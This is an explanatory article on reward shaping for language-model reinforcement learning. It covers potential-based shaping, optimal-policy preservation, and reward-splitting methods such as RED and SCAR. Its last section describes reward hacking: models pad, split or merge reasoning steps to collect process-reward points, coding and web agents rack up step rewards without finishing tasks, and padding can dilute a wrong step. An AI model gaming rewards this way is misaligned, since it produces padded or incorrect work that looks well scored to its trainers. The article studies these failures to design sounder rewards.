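# When step-level rewards preserve or change the outcome-optimal policy

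## Step rewards, outcome rewards and optimal behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models apply it after a model has learned to predict text. They have done so at scale since InstructGPT in 2022, according to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). When a program can check the answer to a problem, as in mathematics or coding, the simplest score is a single number for the finished response, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one.

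The outcome reward comes only at the end and carries little information. A model may write thirty lines of algebra, make a mistake in line 22, and receive a 0 for all thirty. Many training methods therefore add a smaller reward for each reasoning step. These rewards can help a model learn faster, but the behaviour that earns the most total reward may then no longer be the behaviour that gets the most answers right.

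### Text generation as a decision process

The theory of reinforcement learning works with Markov decision processes. Such a process has states, actions, a rule for moving from one state to the next, and a rule for paying rewards, and the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Text fits this scheme neatly. Let $x$ be the prompt and $y_1, y_2, \dots$ the tokens (words or pieces of words) that the model writes. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus everything generated so far:

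$$s_t = (x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}).$$

The action is the next token $y_t$, and the transition appends it to the prefix. An episode, one complete run of the process, ends when the model writes an end-of-text token or reaches a maximum length. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) adds an absorbing state after the end-of-text token, in which no further reward arrives.

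The transition is deterministic because appending a token to a prefix can produce only one new prefix, whereas a cup pushed by a robot may land in any of several places. Yang and colleagues point out that all the randomness therefore comes from the model's choice of tokens. Since text only grows, every prefix has exactly one history, so the prefixes form a tree with the prompt at its root.

The same process can also be defined over larger units. In *Segment-Aligned Policy Optimization for Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2026), an action is a whole reasoning step, and the state is the prompt plus the earlier steps. *Attention as a Compass* (2025) uses the same set-up, with steps the size of a sentence or a paragraph. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) lists rule-based detectors, strict output formats and special tokens as common ways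 to determine where a step ends. All of these methods look for boundaries in text that the model writes, so the model partly controls the number of steps.

One can also treat the entire completion, the finished response to a prompt, as a single action. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes this as the usual view when the reward applies to the whole response. The choice of unit doesn't change the objective for an outcome reward. Han and Hu, for example, give every token a reward of 0 except the last, which receives the full reward, so the sum is the same. The choice matters a great deal for step rewards, because a completion with more steps has more chances to receive them.

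### Rewards, policies and values

Suppose a completion $y$ consists of $K$ steps $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The outcome reward $R(x,y)$ comes once, for the finished response, and equals 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. A step reward $r(x, z_{\le k})$ comes at the end of step $k$ and may depend on everything written up to that point. The total bonus of a completion is the sum of its step rewards:

$$B(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r(x, z_{\le k}).$$

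*Graph Reasoning Paradigm* (2026) distinguishes outcome rewards, which are given only at the terminal state, from process rewards, which are summed over steps. A trainer can also use both at once.

The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards possibly counting for less. If $u_t$ is whatever reward arrives at time $t$, of either kind, the return is

$$G_t = u_t + \gamma u_{t+1} + \gamma^2 u_{t+2} + \cdots,$$

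where the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how quickly the weight on future rewards falls. A discount below 1 favours speed. With $\gamma = 0.99$, in an example from the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a final reward of 1 is worth about 0.86 if it takes 15 steps to reach and about 0.84 if it takes 17.

Text generation usually uses $\gamma = 1$. Discounting keeps an endless sum of rewards from growing without limit, but Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* that a response that always ends doesn't have this problem. Without discounting, a correct answer adds the same amount to the return after two steps as after two hundred, and the return from the prompt is the sum of the completion's rewards.

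A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Here the policy is the language model itself, and multiplying its token probabilities together gives $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of a whole completion. An optimal policy is one with the highest expected total reward. When the outcome reward is the only reward, that means

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_\pi J(\pi), \qquad J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y)\Big].$$

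We write $\in$ because several policies can tie. The inner sum is a weighted average, which reaches its maximum only when all the weight is on the best items. So if nothing restricts the probabilities that a policy can assign, a policy is optimal exactly when, for each prompt, every completion it produces with positive probability is among the highest-scoring ones. The maximum length keeps the number of completions finite, so a highest-scoring one always exists. We can therefore find the optimal policies by listing and comparing completions instead of searching over infinitely many policies.

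The value of a prefix is the expected future reward from that point under a stated policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s].$$

With a 0-or-1 outcome reward and no discount, the value of a partial solution is the chance that the policy will go on to reach a correct answer. This chance depends on the policy, so the same half-written proof may have a value of 0.9 for a strong model and 0.1 for a weak one.

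The advantage of a step is how much taking it changes the expected reward, compared with the value before it:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

The function $Q^\pi$ is the expected return when the policy takes action $a$ first and then carries on as usual. In text, a step leads from $s$ to exactly one new prefix $s'$, so $Q^\pi$ is the step's own reward, written $u(s,a)$, plus the discounted value of that prefix:

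$$Q^\pi(s,a) = u(s,a) + \gamma V^\pi(s').$$

When only the final answer is rewarded and $\gamma = 1$, the value of taking a step that does not finish the response is $V^\pi(s')$, where $s'$ is the state after the step. The advantage is then the chance of success after the step minus the chance before it.

Most step rewards in practice start from a process reward model, or PRM, a second model that scores each reasoning step or prefix. In the common version the score is an estimated probability,

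$$r_\phi(x, z_{\le k}) \approx \Pr(\text{step } k \text{ is correct} \mid x, z_{\le k}),$$

where $\phi$ stands for the PRM's own parameters. Training it requires labels for individual steps. Yang and colleagues trace two sources of these: people who mark every step by hand, and automatic methods that start from a partial solution, sample ways of finishing it, and check how those turn out.

A PRM score can differ from a value, and how much depends on where the labels come from. Lambert notes that traditional labels record whether a step is correct, not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. A true but useless remark can therefore deserve a high score from such a PRM without raising the chance of success. Labels from sampled continuations bring the score closer to a value, but only the value under the policy that generated the samples.

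### A running example

This example illustrates the definitions with invented numbers. The prompt asks for $17 \times 6 - 5$, and we consider four of the possible completions.

| Completion | Content | Steps | PRM scores, in order | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $17 \times 6 = 102$; then $102 - 5 = 97$ | 2 | 0.9, 0.9 | 1 |
| B | $17 \times 6 = 102$; then $102 - 5 = 107$ | 2 | 0.9, 0.2 | 0 |
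| C | A, then three restatements of the result | 5 | 0.9 five times | 1 |
| D | B, then ten filler steps | 12 | 0.9, 0.2, then 0.9 ten times | 0 |

(The upright letters name completions. The total bonus $B(x,y)$ and the advantage $A^\pi$ have nothing to do with completions B and A.)

The PRM gives 0.9 to every step that looks sound, including the restatements and the filler, and 0.2 to the faulty subtraction. A filler step might read "Now check the calculation", with no check following. A score of 0.9 for such a step is plausible, since Gao and colleagues show a solution in which a trained PRM gave between 0.93 and 0.98 to five steps that announced a plan, such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", without carrying any of it out. Emptier lines further down scored between 0.12 and 0.20, so the example's filler has to sound at least a little like reasoning.

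Before training, the policy's chance of success is 0.5 at the prompt and 0.8 after the shared first step, $17 \times 6 = 102$. If every completion started with that step, the two chances would be equal, so the policy must sometimes start in other, less promising ways. The example doesn't specify these other openings and includes their effect only in the 0.5.

### What it means to preserve the optimum

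Gao and colleagues write the combined objective with a coefficient $\alpha$ that sets the weight of the step rewards. In the notation above, it is

$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y) + \alpha B(x,y)\big].$$

Their version also subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. Leaving the penalty aside, the question is whether the same policies maximize both $R + \alpha B$ and $R$. For a single prompt, it is enough to compare the completions with the highest $R + \alpha B$ to those with the highest $R$. In the example, A and C share the highest outcome reward, so a policy is optimal under $R$ exactly when it produces only A or C, in any proportion.

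"Yes" can mean three different things, and writers on the subject do not always keep them apart.

The weakest form is one-way preservation, in which every policy that is optimal under the combined reward is also optimal under $R$, but some policies that are optimal under $R$ may no longer be optimal under the combined reward. Suppose the bonus is $-0.1$ per step and $\alpha = 1$. Completion A now totals 0.8 and C 0.5, while B and D fall below zero. The only optimal policy is now to always write A. That policy was already optimal under $R$, so no accuracy is lost, but C no longer counts as equally good. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) introduces invariance in this one-way form, then restates it in the same sentence as leaving the set of optimal policies unaltered, which is a stronger condition. The one-way form is enough for someone who cares only about accuracy,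 and a trainer who wants shorter answers may even prefer it.

Preservation for a given reward asks for the same optimal set, with nothing added and nothing lost, for the particular $R$ in use. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly which changes of reward have this property. For text without discounting, their condition comes down to the following. Let $r'(s,a)$ be the new reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, all additions included, and let $s'$ be the prefix that results. The optimal set stays the same if there is a function $\Psi$ on prefixes, equal to zero at every finished response, such that

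$$r'(s,a) + \Psi(s') \le \Psi(s) \quad \text{for all } s, a,$$

with equality exactly when $a$ was an optimal action under the old reward. The function $\Psi$ turns out to be the value function of the best policy under the new reward, so the condition requires the new best actions to be the old best actions. (Skalse and colleagues assume a discount below 1. With a maximum length, one can check the undiscounted version by working backwards from the finished responses.) The condition applies at every prefix, even those that no optimal policy ever reaches, which makes it slightly stricter than a comparison of completions from the prompt.

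A bonus can pass this test by luck. For example, a bonus of 2 for any completion ending in 97, again with $\alpha = 1$, gives completions A and C a total of 3 and B and D a total of 0. The optimal set is unchanged, but only because 97 is the right answer. If the question were $17 \times 6 + 5$, the right answer would be 107. With the same bonus, a completion ending in 97 would total 2 and one ending in 107 would total 1, so the best policy under the combined reward would always answer incorrectly.

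Preservation for every reward means that adding the step reward leaves the optimal set unchanged whatever the outcome reward $R$ is, so the designer need not know the right answers in advance. A bonus that has the same total for every completion of a prompt meets this requirement. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives a general form that meets it in any decision process. In this form, step rewards are differences in a potential, which is a function that assigns one number to each state.

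All three versions concern only which policies are best. A reward can preserve the set of best policies and still reorder the rest, and training usually stops at a policy outside that set. Skalse and colleagues raise this point about their own results, noting that because practical algorithms may never find a global optimum, it may be prudent to preserve the order of all policies as well as the set of best ones.

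## The case for leaving the optimum unchanged

Reward shaping is the practice of adding rewards to guide a learner. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues trace the name to the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who got a rat to push a lever by first rewarding any movement towards it. Those early rewards were meant only to get the rat to push the lever sooner. On the strictest view, step rewards should likewise change only how fast a system learns, not what it ends up learning.

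### Bonuses for going nowhere

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments they rewarded the rider for heading towards the goal "but did not punish it for driving away from it". The rider circled the starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres, collecting the reward on part of each circle with no penalty on the rest.

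Toryn Klassen's 2016 presentation of the paper by Ng and colleagues illustrates the problem with a bicycle moving along a row of positions. Each move earns a reward of −1, except the last one, into the goal, which earns 100. Suppose a designer adds 3 for every move in the right direction. A move forward then earns 2 and a move back still earns −1, so going forward and back earns a total of 1. Without a discount or a time limit, repeating this loop earns unlimited reward, so there is no reason to reach the goal.

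*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) retells another example from Ng and colleagues, in which a soccer robot rewarded for touching the ball learned to stand next to it and vibrate. Harutyunyan and colleagues rebuilt the bicycle problem on a 20-by-20 grid, with the goal in the corner opposite the start and a bonus of 1 for each move right or down. A direct route collects about 40 of these bonuses, but a learner that keeps stepping right and left collects one on every second move until the episode times out after 10,000 steps. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the learner with this bonus got worse as training went on. Language models can go wrong in a similar way. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a coding model that earned points for editing files and running commands while its test-pass rate stayed at about 5%.

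Ng and colleagues traced all the older failures to added rewards that were not differences in a potential. Klassen's bicycle shows how to fix this. Suppose the positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and we add the change in potential to the bicycle's reward for each move. A move forward still earns an extra 3, but a move back now loses an extra 3, so a round trip nets −2, the same as before any bonus was added.

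### The theorem and two proofs

Let $u(s,a)$ be the original reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let the potential $\Phi$ be any function on states. Potential-based shaping adds

$$F(s,s') = \gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

for a move from $s$ to $s'$. Ng and colleagues proved that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and vice versa. The proof puts no condition on how good $\Phi$ is. It does need the potential to be zero once the episode is over, and without discounting it also needs every policy to reach an end state eventually. Multiplying $F$ by a weight $\alpha$ makes no difference, since the result is still a potential difference, with $\alpha\Phi$ as the potential.

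One can prove this by adding up the rewards. Suppose an episode passes through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_N$ and collects original rewards $u_0, \dots, u_{N-1}$, with return $G$. The return with shaping is

$$G' = \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \big(u_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = G + \sum_{t=1}^{N} \gamma^{t}\Phi(s_{t}) - \sum_{t=0}^{N-1} \gamma^t \Phi(s_t).$$

Every potential between the first state and the last appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum telescopes:

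$$G' = G + \gamma^N \Phi(s_N) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If $\Phi(s_N) = 0$, shaping changes the return only by $-\Phi(s_0)$. The learner doesn't choose the starting state, which for a language model is the prompt, so every policy's return changes by the same amount and the optimal policy stays the same.

The proof that Ng and colleagues gave works one action at a time. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of an action through the value of the best action after it:

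$$Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[u(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a')\Big].$$

Subtract $\Phi(s)$ from both sides, then add and subtract $\gamma\Phi(s')$ inside the expectation. Since $\Phi(s')$ doesn't depend on the next action, it can move inside the maximum:

$$Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s) = \mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[u(s,a) + \underbrace{\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)}_{F(s,s')} + \gamma \max_{a'} \big(Q^*(s',a') - \Phi(s')\big)\Big].$$

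Now write $Q'(s,a)$ for $Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s)$. The equation above is the Bellman equation for $Q'$ with reward $u + F$, so $Q'$ is the optimal action-value function of the shaped problem:

$$Q'(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - \Phi(s).$$

Within any one state, shaping lowers the value of every action by the same number. The best action is therefore the same as before.

The same identity holds for every policy, and $V^\pi(s)$ also falls by $\Phi(s)$. The advantage $Q^\pi - V^\pi$ therefore does not change, as the lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2023) point out. The ranking of all policies from a given prompt does not change either, and a policy that falls 0.02 short of the best still falls 0.02 short. This meets the stricter standard that Skalse and colleagues suggested, at least when the trainer measures expected return.

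### In what sense the form is necessary

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any added reward that isn't potential-based may produce a suboptimal policy unless one assumes more about the decision process. People often shorten this to "only potential-based rewards preserve the optimum", which is too strong, since the bonus for answering 97 happened to preserve it.

The idea is easiest to see without discounting. If an added reward is not a potential difference, two routes between the same pair of states must collect different total bonuses. (One route may be a loop and the other may be staying put.) If the totals differ by 3, the original reward could make the route with the smaller bonus better by 1. Adding the bonus would then make the other route better by 2, so the learner would prefer the route that is worse under the original reward.

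This argument needs a good deal of freedom. The original reward must be open, and so must the transitions, since the two routes have to exist. According to *Reward Shaping*, the 1999 converse assumes that the transition dynamics are complete. Harutyunyan and colleagues put the same restriction in a footnote: the form is necessary "given no knowledge" of the dynamics. Someone who does know the dynamics may be able to rule out the troublesome routes. In text, two different prefixes never lead to the same state, so the argument does not carry over as it stands. (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, later proved a converse under weaker assumptions.)

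The sufficiency half of the theorem predates the paper usually cited for it. *Reward Shaping* credits Evan Porteus, who published a similar result in 1975 as the "transformation method" and also described changes to the dynamics that leave the optimal policy unchanged.

### The potential at the end of an episode

The telescoped return contains the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, the potential of the state where the episode stops. Different actions can lead to different final states, so this term can change which policy is best. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two end states. Entering the first pays 0 and entering the second pays 100, so the second is plainly better. But suppose a careless designer has given the first a potential of 1000 and the second a potential of 10. From a state with potential 0, the shaped rewards are

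$$0 + 1000\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad 100 + 10\gamma.$$

With the added reward, reaching the worse end state becomes optimal whenever $\gamma > 10/99$, which is true of any usual discount factor. The optimum changes even though the added reward has exactly the form required by the theorem.

The remedy is to set $\Phi(s_N) = 0$ wherever an episode stops and to keep the last shaping reward, which is then $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$. This reward offsets any earlier rise or fall in the potential. Paying no shaping reward on the last move does not work. Grześ had once recommended this, but he explains in the 2017 paper that the same imbalance can then arise in the potentials of the states just before the end.

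Ng and colleagues dealt with rewards for actions taken in a goal state, where no one acts, but the potential of that state affects the reward for the move into it. Klassen's bicycle has a potential of 9 at the goal, which is harmless because there is only one goal. A language model has an enormous number of possible end states, one for each finished response. Without discounting, any potential is harmless at these end states if all finished responses to a prompt share it. With a discount below 1, the shared potential has to be zero, because $\gamma^N c$ depends on the length $N$ for any other constant $c$. Responses cut off at the maximum length also count as finished. Grześ stresses that a state where a time limit ends an episode is terminal, even if the same state can occur in the middle of a longer episode and keep its ordinary potential there.

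The harm from omitting the terminal condition depends on $\alpha$. Suppose a PRM gives scores between 0 and 1, the potential is its score for the latest prefix, and $\gamma = 1$. The leftover is then $\alpha\Phi(s_N)$, which lies between 0 and $\alpha$. With $\alpha$ below 1, it can't lift a wrong answer above a right one, so optimal policies are as accurate as before. But only policies that write the correct completions with the highest final score are now optimal, so the optimum is preserved only in the one-way sense. With $\alpha$ above 1, a wrong answer with a high enough final score can earn more total reward than the right ones.

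### Value as the potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one, so it gives no direct advice on which to choose. The identity $V'(s) = V^*(s) - \Phi(s)$ does suggest one. If $\Phi$ is the optimal value function $V^*$, the shaped problem has an optimal value of zero everywhere. The shaped reward for a single action is then

$$u(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}[V^*(s')] - V^*(s) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s),$$

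which is zero for the best actions and negative for all others. A learner could find the optimal policy by looking one move ahead. Nobody who already knew $V^*$ would need to train anything, of course, but the formula suggests that a rough estimate of the value is a good place to start.

Ng and colleagues tried this on a grid where each move costs 1 and goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8, and otherwise in a random one. Heading for the goal should therefore gain roughly 0.8 of a square per move, which gives the potential

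$$\Phi_0(s) = -\frac{\text{distance to the goal}}{0.8}.$$

They tested $\Phi_0$ and a potential half as large, to see the effect of a poor estimate. In a harder version, the learner had to collect four numbered flags in order before heading for the goal, and the potential was based on the number of subgoals remaining. This is closer to solving a mathematical problem, where progress means finishing parts of it. The estimate can also be computed instead of written by hand. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) describes a method by Cipollone and colleagues, who solve a simplified version of the task and use its optimal value as the potential for the full one. Devidze objects that value-based shaping produces a dense reward that is hard for people to interpret, which is a fair objection if someone has to read the rewards.

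For text, $V^*$ would be a poor choice of potential. With a 0-or-1 outcome reward, it equals 1 at almost every prefix, because the best possible policy could still produce the right answer after any mistake, as long as some room is left. The shaping rewards would therefore be zero at almost every step. The value under an actual, fallible policy is more informative. With that value as the potential, the shaping reward for a step that doesn't end the response is the step's advantage.

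In the running example, the chance of success rises from 0.5 to 0.8 after the shared first step. We assume that it then becomes 1 after the correct subtraction and 0 after the faulty one, and that restatements and filler don't change it. We treat the end-of-text token as a separate final move to a finished response with potential 0, and set $\gamma = \alpha = 1$.

| Completion | Step 1 | Step 2 | Later steps | End of text | Total bonus | Bonus plus outcome |
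|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | +0.3 | +0.2 | none | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| B (wrong, short) | +0.3 | −0.8 | none | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| C (correct, restated) | +0.3 | +0.2 | 0, three times | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| D (wrong, filler) | +0.3 | −0.8 | 0, ten times | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All four completions receive a total bonus of −0.5, the negative of the prompt's potential. The correct ones therefore still score exactly 1 higher than the wrong ones, and A and C still tie. Adding up the raw PRM scores instead would give D a combined total of 10.1 and A only 2.8. The bonuses in the table are still informative, because they penalize the faulty subtraction by 0.8 as soon as the model writes it, while the outcome reward would arrive only ten filler steps later.

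The guarantee doesn't depend on accurate potentials either. If the filler in D wrongly raises the estimator's output from 0 to 0.9 over those ten steps, D receives an extra 0.9 along the way and loses it at the end-of-text token, so the total is still −0.5.

### Splitting the outcome reward instead

There is another way to get the same guarantee. Instead of adding rewards that cancel, a trainer can take the outcome reward itself and hand it out in pieces. If the pieces always add up to the original, every completion keeps its total and the optimum can't move. (Two decision processes with the same expected return for every policy have the same optimal policies, so strictly the pieces need only match on average.)

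The best-known versions come from training on human preferences, where a reward model, trained on people's choices between responses, gives each finished response $y$ a score $\rho(x,y)$. An early one is by Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, who run the reward model on every prefix of the response and pay each token the change in the score:

$$\tilde r_t = \rho(x, y_{\le t}) - \rho(x, y_{\le t-1}).$$

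In Li and colleagues' example, the model answers "Yes" when asked whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, then repeats the question as a statement. The whole response scores 0.8, and most of the credit goes to "Yes", whereas the ordinary method would give the whole reward at the end. The token rewards telescope to $\rho(x,y) - \rho(x,\emptyset)$, the score of the full response minus the score of the prompt alone. They also allow a mixture with weight $w$ on the token rewards and $1-w$ on the usual final reward, which totals $\rho(x,y) - w\,\rho(x,\emptyset)$. Since the last term depends only on the prompt, it can't affect which response is best.

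RED is a form of potential-based shaping. If an unfinished response has potential $w\rho$ and a finished one has potential zero, adding the resulting step rewards to the usual final score gives the same reward as RED at every token.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SCAR*, divide the score differently, with an idea from the theory of cooperative games. They cut a response into $N$ segments, which may be tokens, phrases or sentences, and treat these as players who earn the score together. For any subset $S$ of the segments, $v(S)$ is the reward model's score for the response with all other segments blanked out. A segment's share is its Shapley value, the average amount by which including it raises the score, over all orders in which the segments could join:

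$$\text{SV}_i = \sum_{S \subseteq P \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(N-|S|-1)!}{N!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of all segments. Shapley values always sum to the value of the full set, here $\rho(x,y)$. Cao and colleagues pay each share at the end of its segment, with weight $w$, and pay the remaining $(1-w)\,\rho(x,y)$ at the end of the response. The total is

$$w\,\rho(x,y) + (1-w)\,\rho(x,y) = \rho(x,y)$$

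for any $w$ between 0 and 1. Their theorem, that a policy is optimal under the new rewards exactly when it is optimal under the old ones, follows from this line if "optimal" means the highest expected total from the prompt.

The qualification matters in practice because a segment's Shapley value depends on the text that comes after it. Suppose a reward model gives 1 to any text that states the result 97. In completion A, the second step receives the full 1. In completion C, four segments state the result and each receives a quarter, so the totals are equal. After the second step, however, the model receives no further reward if it stops, but another 0.75 if it adds the three restatements, all of it taken from the second step's share. Cao and colleagues train with PPO, a standard algorithm that credits each token with the rewards that follow it. Such an algorithm would treat restating the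 answer as a gain, even though the total reward is unchanged. RED doesn't have this problem because each of its token rewards depends only on the text up to that token.

How the score was divided made a large difference in the experiments. One baseline gave the whole score at the end, another spread it evenly over all tokens, and the third scheme divided the same total by Shapley values. On summaries of Reddit posts, the average test score was 1.60 with the final reward, 1.68 with the even split and 4.35 with Shapley values. On following instructions, the figures were 6.93, 6.17 and 7.31, so an even split can also do worse than no split. Training stopped well short of any shared optimum, so proponents of optimum-preserving rewards can cite the gap as the faster learning they hoped for.

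Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, criticizes earlier methods because they score partial responses, which differ from the full responses the reward model was trained on. Zhang says SCAR avoids this problem. That seems too favorable, since a response with half its phrases blanked out also differs from ordinary text, and Cao and colleagues list the need for meaningful scores on partial sequences as a limitation. They add that the method may not suit rule-based checkers that look only at a final answer, as in mathematics. Poor scores for partial text make the division of the reward less helpful, but they don't change the total.

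### Use the potential form, or say why not

This is useful in practice because the step rewards can come from an unreliable source. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) had a small model that reads both images and text compare pictures of simulated robot tasks and judge which was nearer the goal. They trained a potential on these judgements and set it to zero at terminal states. An earlier method had used such judgements as the reward itself, so errors could teach the robot the wrong task. When the judgements are used to train a potential instead, the same errors only reduce the speed-up. Müller and Kudenko could therefore use cheaper, less accurate models and still accelerate learning.

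In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) recommend that anyone who shapes rewards with a language model either use the potential form, which guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same, or explicitly justify a more general one. In their set-up, a language model breaks a task into subgoals and rates from 0 to 1 how close an agent is to the current one. The potential is this rating times a constant $c$. Their examples of systems outside the guarantee are Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes the reward function as code and a bad output can change the optimal policy. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) comes close to following the recommendation. It states outright that its generated rewards, which include items such as penalties for stagnation, carry no guarantee, but it does not fully justify using them.

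Hounwanou and colleagues offer a proof and a check on a three-state problem, where the best policy stayed the same under four different potentials, one of them up to 20 times the size of the original reward. With a potential of 1 everywhere, the optimal value fell from 0.90 to 0.71, which is $0.90 - 1 + 0.81$. The 0.81 is the leftover term that Grześ warned about, and it appears because the end state also had a potential of 1. It doesn't change the best policy here because the problem has only one end state and reaching it quickly was already best. The paper doesn't claim that shaping speeds up learning, and it concedes that a bad potential can slow learning arbitrarily. The one training experiment ran with shaping turned off because the ratings took too long to compute.

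Their formula has a more serious gap. For a move from $s$ to $s'$ under subgoal $g$, the step reward is

$$\gamma\Phi(s',g) - \Phi(s,g).$$

If the agent completes $g$ with this move, the next step reward subtracts $\Phi(s',g')$, where $g'$ is the new subgoal, and the two terms for $s'$ no longer cancel. A finished subgoal has a potential near 1 and a new one may have a potential near 0, so each switch can leave the agent with an extra reward of about $c$. This milestone bonus can change the optimal policy. The three-state check could not have revealed the problem because it had no subgoal switches. Using $\gamma\Phi(s',g')$ as the first term, and setting the potential to zero when the episode ends, would restore the cancellation.

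## How models collect step rewards by padding, splitting and merging steps

The simplest way to train with a PRM is to use the sum of its step rewards, without adjustment, as the reward. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) defines the step-level objective this way. The model can then earn more by changing the number of steps. It can't return to an earlier state as the bicycle did, but it can keep adding steps until it reaches its length limit.

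### Paying by the step

The table shows the running example again, now with raw PRM scores and $\alpha = 0.2$. The last two columns use the average of the scores instead of their sum.

| Completion | Steps | Total score | Outcome plus summed bonus | Average score | Outcome plus averaged bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (correct, short) | 2 | 1.8 | 1.36 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| B (wrong, short) | 2 | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.55 | 0.11 |
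| C (correct, restated) | 5 | 4.5 | 1.90 | 0.90 | 1.18 |
| D (wrong, filler) | 12 | 10.1 | 2.02 | 0.84 | 0.17 |

With summed scores, the padded wrong answer wins. In general, a wrong completion $y_w$ beats a correct one $y_r$ when

$$\alpha\,\big[B(x,y_w) - B(x,y_r)\big] > 1.$$

At $\alpha = 0.2$, the wrong completion, B, must outscore A by more than 5 points. B starts 0.7 behind and each filler step adds 0.9, so seven filler steps are enough. A smaller $\alpha$ only raises the number of filler steps needed, to 57 at $\alpha = 0.02$.

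This comparison is a little unfair to correct answers, because a model can pad those too. Adding ten filler steps to A raises its reward to 3.16, which beats D. Under a length limit, the best policy depends on how much filler a correct solution displaces. Suppose the limit is 400 tokens, a filler step takes 4 tokens and a correct solution takes 40. A response made only of filler has 100 steps and earns $0.2 \times 90 = 18$. Including the solution would displace ten filler steps, losing 1.8 in reward and gaining only 1.36, so the best policy never answers the question. If the solution took 20 tokens, it would displace filler worth only 0.9, and the best policy would answer correctly and pad the rest. A summed bonus may therefore only make responses longer on easy problems but reduce accuracy on hard ones, where solutions are long.

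Agents with a limited number of actions show the same pattern. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a model that edits video by calling tools. When its weight was fixed, the process reward kept rising after the 30th update while the outcome reward fell. Late in training, the model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final result. Lowering the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 reduced the problem, but on three task types the model then scored about the same as with the outcome reward alone (0.568 against 0.559). When each step earned its own reward, the web agents in *What Broke & Why* kept filling in form fields and never submitted the form.

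A model can also raise its bonus without writing anything useless. It could split the first step of A into three:

$$10 \times 6 = 60, \qquad 7 \times 6 = 42, \qquad 60 + 42 = 102.$$

Splitting a step into $m$ parts that each get the same score as the original step multiplies its total reward by $m$. For example, if a step that scores 0.9 is split into three parts that also score 0.9 each, the total reward rises from 0.9 to 2.7.

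A model can easily split one step into several when a newline or delimiter is enough to start a new step, as in most of the methods that *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (2025) covers. For example, *ExpRL* (Xiang, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) separates steps at three hash marks, which its model writes between steps by default. The survey adds that a cut in an awkward place can make a PRM penalize a valid but unfinished step, so where the boundaries fall can change the scores as well as the number of rewards.

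### Averaging the scores

Dividing the total by $K$ removes the direct payment for extra steps. If scores lie between 0 and 1, the averaged bonus can't exceed $\alpha$, so with $\alpha$ below 1 no wrong answer can overtake a correct one. The model can still raise its average, however. If a completion has $K$ steps with total score $S$, adding $n$ filler steps that each score $q$ changes the average to

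$$\frac{S + nq}{K + n},$$

which approaches $q$ as $n$ grows. Any added step that scores above the current average raises it. In the table, ten filler steps lift the average of the wrong solution from 0.55 to 0.84, although its subtraction is as wrong as before. The filler dilutes the bad step.

Merging steps can also hide a bad one. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, for an average of 0.77. If the model writes all three as one step and the PRM gives that step 0.9, the average rises to 0.9. This works only when the PRM overlooks weak parts of long steps. When step scores are summed and most are negative, merging can also raise the total because there are fewer negative scores to add.

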